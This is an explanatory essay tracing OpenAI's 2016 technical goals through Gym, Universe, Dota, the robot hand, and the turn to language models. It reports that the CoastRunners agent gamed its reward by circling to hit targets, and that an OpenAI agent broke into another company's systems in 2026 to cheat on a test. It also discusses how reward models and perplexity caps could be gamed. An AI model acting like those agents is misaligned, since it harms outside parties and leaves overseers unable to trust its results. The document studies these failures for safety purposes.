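# OpenAI's "Technical Goals" Post of June 2016

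## What the post said and how firm a plan it was

*OpenAI technical goals* is a short post that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, published on its website on 20 June 2016. In it OpenAI (2016) set itself four goals: to measure its own progress, to get a robot to do housework, to build a program that understands language well enough to be useful, and to solve many different games with a single program. Research director Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Greg Brockman, and co-chairs Sam Altman and Elon Musk signed it. Published more than six years before ChatGPT, the post is an early public record of how the founders meant to reach general AI before language models became the main focus of their work.

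OpenAI was then six months old. Brockman later wrote that the idea dated from a dinner in August 2015, to which Musk and Altman brought a "crisp vision" of a project that would build safe AI for the benefit of humanity. Rivalry with Google was also a motive. In May 2015 Altman had written to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". That email is in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong that draws mostly on the later lawsuit between the two men. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that Musk feared most. In *Introducing OpenAI*, published on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world and would owe nothing to shareholders.

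OpenAI was small. The announcement named nine researchers and engineers, and Altman remembered "15 nerds" in OpenAI's anniversary essay, *Ten years* (2025). By July 2017 it had 55 people, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, so the June 2016 figure was probably somewhere in between.

OpenAI also had less money than its announcement suggested. The announcement said donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had urged Brockman to use that figure less than three weeks earlier, because $100 million risked "sounding hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported OpenAI's later account that Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and the other donors together gave over $90 million. The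 founders had expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the pledge in the first few years, so the shortfall may not have hurt them in 2016. Still, building a robot to do housework was an ambitious goal for a few dozen people at most.

### The vocabulary

An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and whose results someone can judge. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts in, such as a game, a simulator, a website or a room. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, that measures how well the agent is doing, and *reinforcement learning* means training the agent by trial and error to collect more of it. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) gives the example of an agent whose task is to minimise the number of dirty surfaces in a building. The building is the environment, and the agent gets more reward when fewer surfaces are dirty.

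Two other terms matter for what came later, though the post uses neither. A *language model* is a neural network, a program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to fit its data. It learns to predict text, and further training can teach it to follow instructions. *Pre-training* is the general training on a large body of data that comes before any training for a particular use.

### The post, from top to bottom

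The post opens with OpenAI's mission to "build safe AI" and to spread its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. OpenAI then promised to be open, saying it wanted to build AI as part of a larger community and to share its plans and capabilities along the way. In January 2016, however, Sutskever had privately told the other three that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, though sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, for the sake of recruitment. OpenAI also promised to say more about the laboratory's governance later that year, which is the only item in the post with a date.

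The first goal was a measure of intelligence. OpenAI conceded that defining one is tricky but wanted it to track progress and focus its research. It proposed a "living metric", which would change over time, for how well an agent achieves what its user intended across a wide range of environments. These would include games, robotics and language tasks, and would come from Gym, the toolkit OpenAI had released that April to give reinforcement learning tasks a common programming interface. The shared format would let a single agent attempt all of them.

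Before turning to its projects, OpenAI set aside a "significant fraction" of its effort for fundamental research, especially on ideas that did not fit its current view of the field. It explained that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal."

The other three goals are the projects, and OpenAI had already formed teams around them.

OpenAI aimed to enable a robot bought from someone else to do basic housework. Engineers already had techniques for particular household tasks, but OpenAI bet that learning algorithms could become reliable enough to produce a general-purpose robot.

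The language agent was to carry out a complex task that a person described in words, and to ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. OpenAI said that in 2016 there were promising algorithms for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating. These are *supervised* tasks, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. There were none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and OpenAI expected to have to invent new "learning algorithms and paradigms" for them.

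The goal of the games project was a single agent that could solve any game in the first version of the metric. OpenAI thought this would take significant advances in reinforcement learning and in generative models, which learn to produce data similar to the data they have seen. It said DeepMind's work on games had inspired the project.

OpenAI chose each project on the list for its potential to improve results on the metric, not because it wanted a housekeeping robot or a champion game player for its own sake. It wrote that the teams intended both to solve the problems and "to develop general learning algorithms in the process". Those algorithms would make agents more capable, and the metric would measure the gain. OpenAI also expected progress on one project to help the others, because all of them had "shared cores".

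The December announcement helps explain why this needed spelling out. OpenAI recalled there that early researchers had thought solving chess would lead them to the algorithms of human-level intelligence, but they ended up with a search through a huge number of moves, which was of little use for anything else. Any laboratory that picks a hard task as a step towards a larger goal runs the same risk, because its team can complete the task with a method that brings the goal no closer. OpenAI's safeguard in 2016 was to have one agent work in many environments and to use methods that learn instead of methods that engineers write by hand. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody building the metric and holding the projects to it, since a team that only wants to win at one game has good reason to specialise.

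At the end of the post, OpenAI warned that the work had only just begun, that details might change as data came in, and that it expected to add projects.

### A post about safety?

OpenAI's website lists the post under "Safety", though that label may well have been added later. It fits poorly, because the word "safe" appears only in the mission sentence and none of the four goals is safety research.

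Such research did come out that week, under other names. On 21 June, one day after the goals, Dario Amodei and five co-authors submitted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Researchers at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, led the paper, and OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford supplied co-authors. OpenAI put out its own summary the same day, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper for Google on 22 June. It covers five problems:

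- how an agent can explore without causing a catastrophe
- how a system can cope when its data differ from what it trained on
- how to avoid damaging side effects
- how to stop an agent from gaming its reward
- how to supervise an agent when human feedback is scarce

The fourth of these bears directly on the metric. The cleaning agent can improve its score by cleaning, but also by not looking at dirty surfaces or by making new messes to clean up. OpenAI had defined its metric by the user's *intended* goal, whereas an environment returns only the reward that somebody wrote into it, and the paper is largely about the difference between the two. The words "intended goal" therefore put a safety problem at the centre of the goals post, though OpenAI offered no method there for dealing with it. According to the summary of 21 June, some of the paper's problems were already being added to Gym.

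### The robot in the headlines

Reporters focused on the robot. In *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve*, Vanian (2016) wrote in Fortune on the evening of 20 June that OpenAI was creating an "off-the-shelf" robot "that others can manufacture" and aimed to design it outside any corporation. This was the reverse of the plan, since OpenAI had written "off-the-shelf; not manufactured by OpenAI", meaning that it would buy a robot and supply the learning software. Vanian seems to have read the second half of that phrase as an offer to let other manufacturers use OpenAI's design. The article gave the language goal half a sentence at the end and did not mention the metric or the games.

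VentureBeat did better, quoting the robot sentence correctly and covering all four goals, but it also opened with the robot, alongside a "chatbot", and left the metric until last. Neither article conveyed that the projects were meant as a way to develop general algorithms, the part of the post a machine learning researcher would have cared about.

### The "Special projects" of July

OpenAI had said it would add projects, and within six weeks it listed four more in *Special projects* (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016), published on 28 July. Amodei, the first author of the safety paper, was by then signing posts for OpenAI.

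The first was to detect whether someone was secretly using a breakthrough AI system, perhaps from traces in the news, financial markets or online games. The second was to build an agent that could win online programming competitions, on the grounds that a program able to write other programs would be very powerful. The third was to defend against hackers who make heavy use of AI. The last was to build a very large simulation in which many long-lived agents would interact, learn, discover language and pursue various goals.

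In June OpenAI reported that it had formed teams, whereas in July it invited any strong machine learning expert who wanted to start work on one of these four problems to apply. The reasons for choosing them also differed. Sutskever and colleagues picked the July problems for their broad implications or because they dealt with consequences of AI development. Two of them, covert AI and cyber defence, concern people misusing AI, which is nearer to safety work than anything in the June post.

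The programming goal was met, but late. In July 2017 Sutskever forecast that AIs would consistently win programming competitions within three years. In December 2025 Altman wrote, without naming a contest, that OpenAI had an AI able to beat "most of our smartest people at our most difficult intellectual competitions".

### How settled the plan was

Altman has since described the early laboratory as having almost no plan. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he recalled about 14 people looking at whiteboards and discussing what they should do, with strong conviction "but no real kind of like action plan". He said that the idea of large language models was "still very far off" and that "we're trying to play video games". In his anniversary essay for OpenAI, he also wrote that it was difficult in those days to work out what specifically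 to work on.

Brockman remembers more of a plan. He told Tech Brew in 2020 (*On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*) that in November 2015 he had written down three steps: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning (finding structure in unlabelled data), and gradually learn more complicated things. He added in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that the founders already pictured an AI that would work from screen pixels, keyboard and mouse, and so could take on any task at a computer.

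Both men were speaking in hindsight, and each account suits the man who gave it. Altman used the same interview to argue against grand strategies that work backwards from a distant aim, and a founding without a plan supports that argument. Brockman's third step is vague enough to fit almost anything OpenAI did afterwards, but there is evidence from the time for his first two. In November 2015 the project was still part of YC Research, the research arm of Altman's startup accelerator Y Combinator. A draft of the launch announcement from that month promised work towards breakthroughs in "unsupervised and reinforcement learning", with beneficial general AI as the long-term goal.

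The emails of early 2016 are better evidence than either man's memory, and they show that the people writing them were sure of their direction but admitted they did not yet know how to build AI. In February Musk wanted something significant within six to nine months, to show "that we are for real". Sutskever answered that a "conventionally significant result" was achievable in that time, simply because the staff were very good. He expected a result that changed the field to be harder and take longer, though he had "a not unreasonable plan for that as well". He also wrote that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". The admission about missing ideas appeared in the public post four months later, in more polite words.

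Brockman was even vaguer about the organisation's aims. In March 2016 a fact checker for Wired sent him questions, and he showed Musk his draft answers. He proposed to say that OpenAI would, at any given time, take whatever action seemed likely to benefit the world most. He did not claim to have all the answers, and described OpenAI as an organisation that could look for them. Musk replied, "Sounds good." Brockman had made a similar point about the science around the time of the launch, in Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, saying that breakthroughs could not be rushed and that nobody knew where they would come.

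The June post looks like a list of bets. In it, OpenAI commits to working on learning algorithms, trying them on three kinds of problem and measuring progress with a common metric. The post contains no budget, no order of priority and, apart from the metric, no test of when a goal would count as met. Even Altman's account is consistent with a plan this limited. He told the Sequoia audience that the laboratory had "a few directions that we really wanted to bet on" and that it built systems, including a video game player and a robot hand, to find out whether its research was working. Work on language models, he said, began separately, when "one person, and then eventually a team" got excited about unsupervised learning. If he is right, OpenAI's most important line of work came less from the three projects than from the effort it had reserved for ideas outside them.

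## One measure of progress and one agent for many games

Goals 1 and 4 of the post depend on each other. Goal 4 covered every game in the first version of the metric, so the games team could not finish its work, or know how much work there was, until somebody had chosen the games.

### How the metric was to work

Gym was meant to supply the environments. An agent in Gym sends an action, and the environment returns an observation (what the agent can now see), a reward and a marker that shows whether the episode is over. Every environment accepts the same few commands, as *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) explains, so a researcher can switch environments with little new code. Gym's first release had Atari games, Go on two board sizes, simulated robots, small control problems from the research literature, and exercises such as adding long numbers.

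Goal 4 required more than shared commands. An Atari game returns a screen image and accepts joystick moves, while a simulated robot returns its joint positions and accepts motor forces, so an agent built for one cannot read the other's observations. OpenAI therefore planned a "unified action and observation space", meaning one format for everything an agent sees and does.

In 2016, Gym did not yet test general ability. Brockman and colleagues expected agents to learn each task from scratch, and left training on a sequence of tasks for later. Gym also had no hidden test set, so researchers could tune a program to the same tasks used to score it. To guard against this, Brockman and colleagues asked users to publish their code and a write-up for others to judge. They also warned that anyone with enough computing power can raise a final score, so the scores can reflect differences in computers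 rather than algorithms. They therefore wanted to measure how quickly an agent learned as well.

In OpenAI Gym, an environment got a new version number whenever it changed, because old and new results were no longer comparable. A "living metric" would have had this problem on a larger scale. Scores from 2016 and 2018 would have come from different tests, and the post did not explain how OpenAI would compare them.

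The idea of a common interface has lasted. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) offered *Gymnasium*, a library of the same kind, arguing that a lack of standards was still holding back research.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

OpenAI's definition of the metric closely resembles one in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which the post does not cite. After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists and others, Legg and Hutter settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." OpenAI wanted to measure how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

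Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence, a single number.
- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
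- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a description ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much.

An agent needs breadth to score well. Legg and Hutter ranked the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learner that picks up simple patterns wherever it finds them, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Their formula defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment and nobody can run an agent in infinitely many of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, wrote that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

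The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematics.

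OpenAI added the word "intended". In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward defines the goal, so an agent that collects all the reward has succeeded by definition.

OpenAI left the weights out altogether. An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose two agents have these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Games | Robotics | Language | Overall, equal weights | Overall, half the weight on games |
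|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Equal weights favour B, the all-rounder. If games get half the weight, and robotics and language a quarter each, A wins comfortably. A overtakes B once games carry more than three-eighths of the total weight, only slightly more than an equal third. Counting every environment once would still have been a choice of weights, because games far outnumbered everything else in the collection OpenAI later built.

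### Universe

For a shared format, OpenAI copied the one that people use. On 5 December 2016 it released a platform on which an agent works a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. The announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), describes the process:

1. Universe starts a program, such as a game or a web browser, inside a sealed container and connects the agent to it by remote desktop.
2. The agent receives the picture on the screen as pixels, up to 60 times a second.
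3. The agent sends back keyboard and mouse events.
4. For a game with an on-screen score, a separate neural network reads the score from the screen, and Universe passes it to the agent as the reward.

This let OpenAI turn almost any program into an environment without access to its code. People could attempt the same tasks with the same controls, which gave a human score for comparison.

The release included 1,000 Flash games (small games that run in a browser), but only 100 of them had a reward. It also included 80 small browser tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. As a trial, OpenAI trained an agent to play Pong, a simple table-tennis game, at four times normal speed. After an hour of training, the agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while humans scored −11. At that speed, the game is largely a test of reflexes.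 On some browser tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning had difficulty finding any behaviour that earned a reward, so OpenAI had to train agents to imitate recordings of people instead.

OpenAI wanted a single agent that would use its experience of many tasks to master unfamiliar ones quickly. It promised a benchmark for this ability, known as *transfer learning*, "in upcoming weeks". It also promised smaller benchmarks to start with, tools that would let outsiders add environments, and a public dataset of human play. OpenAI seems never to have released the tools or the dataset. The instructions in the code repository for OpenAI's *Universe* still list both as upcoming, below a notice that OpenAI has dropped the software in favour of a successor.

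That successor was Gym Retro, which runs old console games. OpenAI used it for a transfer learning contest in April 2018, sixteen months after promising a benchmark. The contest was much smaller than the promised benchmark, since all its levels came from one series, *Sonic the Hedgehog*. In its announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), OpenAI admitted that its researchers "weren't able to get good results" from Universe. Programs in Universe kept running while the agent computed its next move, and they ran only in real time, so researchers could not speed up training. Reading a game's state from the screen was also unreliable. These faults were inherent in the design, because Universe could be so general only by having agents use software just as people do. OpenAI last changed *universe-starter-agent* (2016), the example agent supplied with Universe, two days after announcing the contest.

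Agents struggled even with new levels of a familiar game. They had about 18 hours to learn each unseen Sonic level, and people did far better with one hour. The best of the 229 teams that submitted agents scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, according to the results post for OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018). In *Gym Retro* (2018), which brought the collection to over 1,000 games, OpenAI called generalising between different games "the harder problem" and looked forward to reporting progress over the next year. It archived the code of *Gym Retro* in May 2026.

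### A high score for the wrong thing

Sixteen days after releasing Universe, OpenAI published *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that scored well in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. OpenAI's researchers had added the game, *CoastRunners*, to an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would show how well an agent raced. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and gives none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

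The agent did well in this environment by Legg and Hutter's formula because it collected a great deal of reward. It failed by OpenAI's own definition, but OpenAI could only tell by watching it. Clark and Amodei suggested letting agents imitate people, having people rate the agent's behaviour, or training on many similar games so that an agent might infer that the point of a race is to finish it. They warned that training on similar games could also go wrong, since an agent might carry over the wrong lesson. More capable agents still have this problem. Semafor reported in *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) that an agent broke into another company's systems in July 2026 to cheat on a test.

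### From many games to one

While Universe faltered, OpenAI put its largest games effort into Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI started with one-against-one matches in 2017 and then trained a full team, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. Matches are long, and players can see only part of the game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) counted about 20,000 decisions per match in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by playing against its latest version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest.

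On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, losing to 29 teams. The win rate is slightly inflated, because OpenAI counted 3,140 games that the human side abandoned as wins, and a few of those players may have left for unrelated reasons.

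OpenAI Five was a much narrower answer to goal 4 than Universe. The network received about 16,000 values describing the game's state, not pixels, partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. It could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Engineers wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, and added rewards for intermediate steps like gathering resources. In 2015 OpenAI had pointed to chess programs that solved chess and little else, and its Dota agent was nearly as specialized.

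The learning method was more general than the agent. Berner and colleagues used an existing algorithm and credited their success mainly to scale. They ran thousands of graphics processors for months, and each training step used 50 to 150 times as much data as a step for DeepMind's Go program. OpenAI's main finding was thus the effect of computing power, which Brockman and his co-authors had treated three years earlier, in the Gym paper, as something that could spoil a comparison between algorithms.

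### Whether the games were a misstep

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's browser tasks, said in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games were "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had wanted an agent that could do office work on a computer, but he now considers even that project "way too early". An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. He thinks it first needs good *representations*, internal encodings of what it sees and reads, which pre-training a language model supplies.

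OpenAI's results from the time fit this explanation. Its browser agents needed human demonstrations to get started. In the Sonic contest, one algorithm nearly doubled its score on new levels when OpenAI first trained it on other levels, which is a small-scale form of pre-training. The Dota team reported that its extra rewards were important for successful training, which suggests that winning alone would have been too rare a signal to learn from.

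There is still a case for the Dota work. In OpenAI's anniversary essay, Altman counted the one-against-one matches of 2017 among that year's "foundational results", because they "pushed reinforcement learning to new levels of scale". He was not replying to Karpathy, and the two views are compatible. Karpathy objects mainly to the order of the steps, and experience of running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors would have been useful to OpenAI once it had pre-trained models to apply it to. Nobody can know how quickly OpenAI would have gained that experience without a video game.

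Goal 4 is hard to mark as met or missed because OpenAI appears never to have published a final list of games for the first metric. The Sonic scores of 2018 are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026, because the method has changed. Karpathy told Patel that developers now train computer-using agents on top of a language model, and that these agents are "a lot more competent" than the first round, though perhaps still missing some parts. They use much the same screen and controls as Universe agents did, but they start with knowledge that those agents lacked.

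### Two yardsticks in 2026

Researchers still want one number for general ability. The research group Epoch AI produces one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining many benchmarks. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model's ability can be compared with a benchmark's difficulty. A model does not have to be tested on every benchmark, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models come to do well on the old ones. OpenAI's living metric would have needed a similar way to link its versions.

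Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, starting in April 2024. It noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. If those developments explain the faster growth, reinforcement learning, the technique behind the Dota agent, has proved useful after all, when added to the pre-training that Karpathy says had to come first.

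A statistical fit removes the need to set weights by hand, but people still choose the benchmarks. A deeper objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. If he is right, the index may rise "twice as fast" without the models' abilities improving twice as fast.

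Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the Dota paper, has proposed a very different measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to the word fragment that comes next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

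OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

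On 30 November Altman and Brockman included the measure in a larger proposal. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. In 2016 they wanted a metric to speed up their research. Perplexity also leaves out most of what they wanted to measure then. OpenAI measures it before the later training that turns a model into an agent, so the measurement involves no user and no goal.

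Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Each company tests on its own code, so their losses are not comparable. Loss also does not capture what a model gains after pre-training. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. A cap on loss alone would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". The boat race suggests one reason, since that agent learned through reinforcement learning to chase points at the expense of the race.

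Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems himself, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the gains made outside pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that developers could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" would presumably predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They thought a cap on perplexity would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. The Rupture Brief noted that neither of the two OpenAI essays provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan raised the idea of placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

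## The household robot and the language agent

OpenAI first pursued goals 2 and 3 with separate methods. It stopped working on robots in 2020 for lack of data and put more of its effort into language models. When it returned to robots, a language model turned out to be one of the best ways to control them.

### Learning to handle objects in simulation

General housework is harder for a robot than a single chore because homes differ, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every mug, drawer and pet. OpenAI planned to solve this with learning algorithms, although it expected them to become reliable enough only "eventually". It also called robotics a good testbed for AI, so the work had a purpose even if it never produced a household robot.

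Learning by trial and error takes a lot of practice. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), the algorithms of the day would have needed years on a physical robot to learn to turn an object in its hand. A simulator can supply that practice quickly, but it is never quite accurate. OpenAI's simulator could not model the robot's soft rubber fingertips or the way its tendons stretched. A program that learns in a single inaccurate simulation may come to rely on the simulation's errors and fail on the real robot.

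OpenAI's answer was *domain randomisation*. Its researchers trained the program in a huge number of simulations, varying friction, other physical properties and the appearance of objects in the images. A program that can do the task in all of them is more likely to do it in reality, because the real world resembles one more variation.

The first major result was Dactyl, a system that controlled a commercial robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. Dactyl's task was to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. One neural network estimated the block's position from three cameras, and another selected the finger movements. The second network had a memory, which let it adjust to the friction and other properties of the hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) explains that OpenAI gave Dactyl no human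 demonstrations to copy.

With randomisation, Dactyl made a median of 13 successful turns in a row when motion sensors tracked the block, and 11.5 when it relied on cameras. Without randomisation the median was zero. Randomisation increased the simulated practice Dactyl needed from three years to about 100, which OpenAI's computers completed in 50 hours.

OpenAI trained Dactyl with the same learning algorithm and code that its Dota 2 team used, which supports its 2016 claim that the projects had "shared cores". The trained hand was much less general than the algorithm, which is a problem for a household robot because it cannot stop for new training whenever it meets a new shape. OpenAI had to train a new network for an eight-sided prism. That network worked well, but one for a sphere managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because nobody had randomised how things roll.

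### The Rubik's Cube

OpenAI had been working towards a harder task since May 2017, and in October 2019 it showed the same kind of hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Dactyl's researchers had set the range of each random property themselves. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes how they automated this step:

1. Training starts in a single simulation with nothing randomised.
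2. When the network does well enough, the software widens the range of a property such as the cube's size or the friction of the fingers.
3. The network practises in the wider range until it does well again, and the software repeats the process.

The hand succeeded 60 per cent of the time on scrambles that took 15 face turns to solve, and 20 per cent of the time on the hardest scrambles, which took 26. It could keep working while a researcher prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

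These percentages come from very few attempts. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, tested each version of the system ten times:

| Randomisation and training time | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Average moves completed | Successes, half scramble | Successes, full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
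| Automatic, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The automatic method made a modest difference after two weeks of training and a large one after months, so much of the gain again came from computing power. The last row matters most for housework, because ordinary household objects have no sensors to track their position.

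Critics accused OpenAI of overstating the result. *Cube Controversy* lists their complaints: an existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn, the cube had sensors inside it, and the robot could do nothing else. OpenAI had credited Kociemba's algorithm, and its research concerned the hand's dexterity, so the first complaint is mostly about the headline. The third is more serious for goal 2, because OpenAI had wanted a general-purpose robot and, after years of work, had a hand that could manipulate a puzzle.

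### Why the first robotics team closed

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. The public learned of this in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba said that OpenAI could make huge progress wherever it had data, and that a lack of data was holding it back in robotics. The company also gave as a reason its faster progress in reinforcement learning with human feedback.

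The shortage remained despite the cube-solving system's 13,000 years of simulated practice, a figure reported by VentureBeat, because all of that practice was with a cube in a hand. A simulator produces experience only of what its programmers have put into it. Nobody had built a simulation of everything that happens in a home, but people had already written about most of it. Zaremba said the team had expected to go very far with "self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He now thought that pre-training gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

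Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and said a robotics company would probably have continued with it. Oitzman (2021) reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* that Zaremba could imagine returning to robots once video models were powerful enough, though these needed far more computing power than text models.

### How predicting text met the language goal

Supervised learning worked for translation in 2016, but not for three abilities OpenAI wanted: holding a conversation, fully understanding a document and following complex instructions. To train a translation program, researchers collected sentences and their translations. This method works when a task has clear right answers and people can supply enough of them. But a conversation can continue in many good ways, and nobody could write out the correct response to every instruction. A program trained this way on one task was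 also of little use for other tasks.

Predicting text avoids the need for such answers, because the next word in any document shows whether the prediction was right, so any book or web page can be used for training. The task also draws on many abilities. Knowing whether a customer liked a product helps to predict the end of their review. Predicting the last line of a calculation is easier for a program that can do the arithmetic, and predicting a reply in a dialogue takes some grasp of what the other person asked. Training a model to predict text therefore encourages it to learn these abilities, although nobody sets them as separate tasks.

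OpenAI saw an early sign of this in 2017. Its researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had told the network about sentiment. Altman later described this "sentiment neuron" as the point where OpenAI saw a language model "undeniably learn semantics rather than just syntax", meaning as well as grammar. The network was far from able to hold a conversation, but the result suggested that prediction could teach a program something its makers had not asked for.

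With GPT in 2018, OpenAI turned the idea into a general method. It pre-trained one network on a large collection of books, then briefly trained it further for each language task. The network did well on a range of tests for which other researchers had designed separate systems. Its successors were larger and trained on more text. By GPT-3 in 2020, users could often skip the further training and instead describe a task in the prompt, with a few examples.

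A model that predicts text does not necessarily do what its user wants. If someone types a question, a list of similar questions is also a plausible continuation. Training on human preferences helped to close this gap:

1. People compare two outputs and choose the better one.
2. A second network learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly.

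OpenAI and DeepMind first showed this method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, so the technique that made language models follow instructions came from research on agents. It also addressed the problem behind the boat race, because the reward was based on people's judgements of the behaviour instead of a game's score. However, a model can still learn to get high rewards from the second network without doing what people want. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, combined pre-training with training on examples of good dialogue and on people's preferences.

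OpenAI was right in 2016 that it would need a new approach to language, but predicting text was already an old idea. The newer discovery was how much a large network could learn from it. Of the three abilities, conversation and following complex instructions are now everyday uses of ChatGPT. The third, "fully" understanding a document, is harder to judge because the post gave no test for it.

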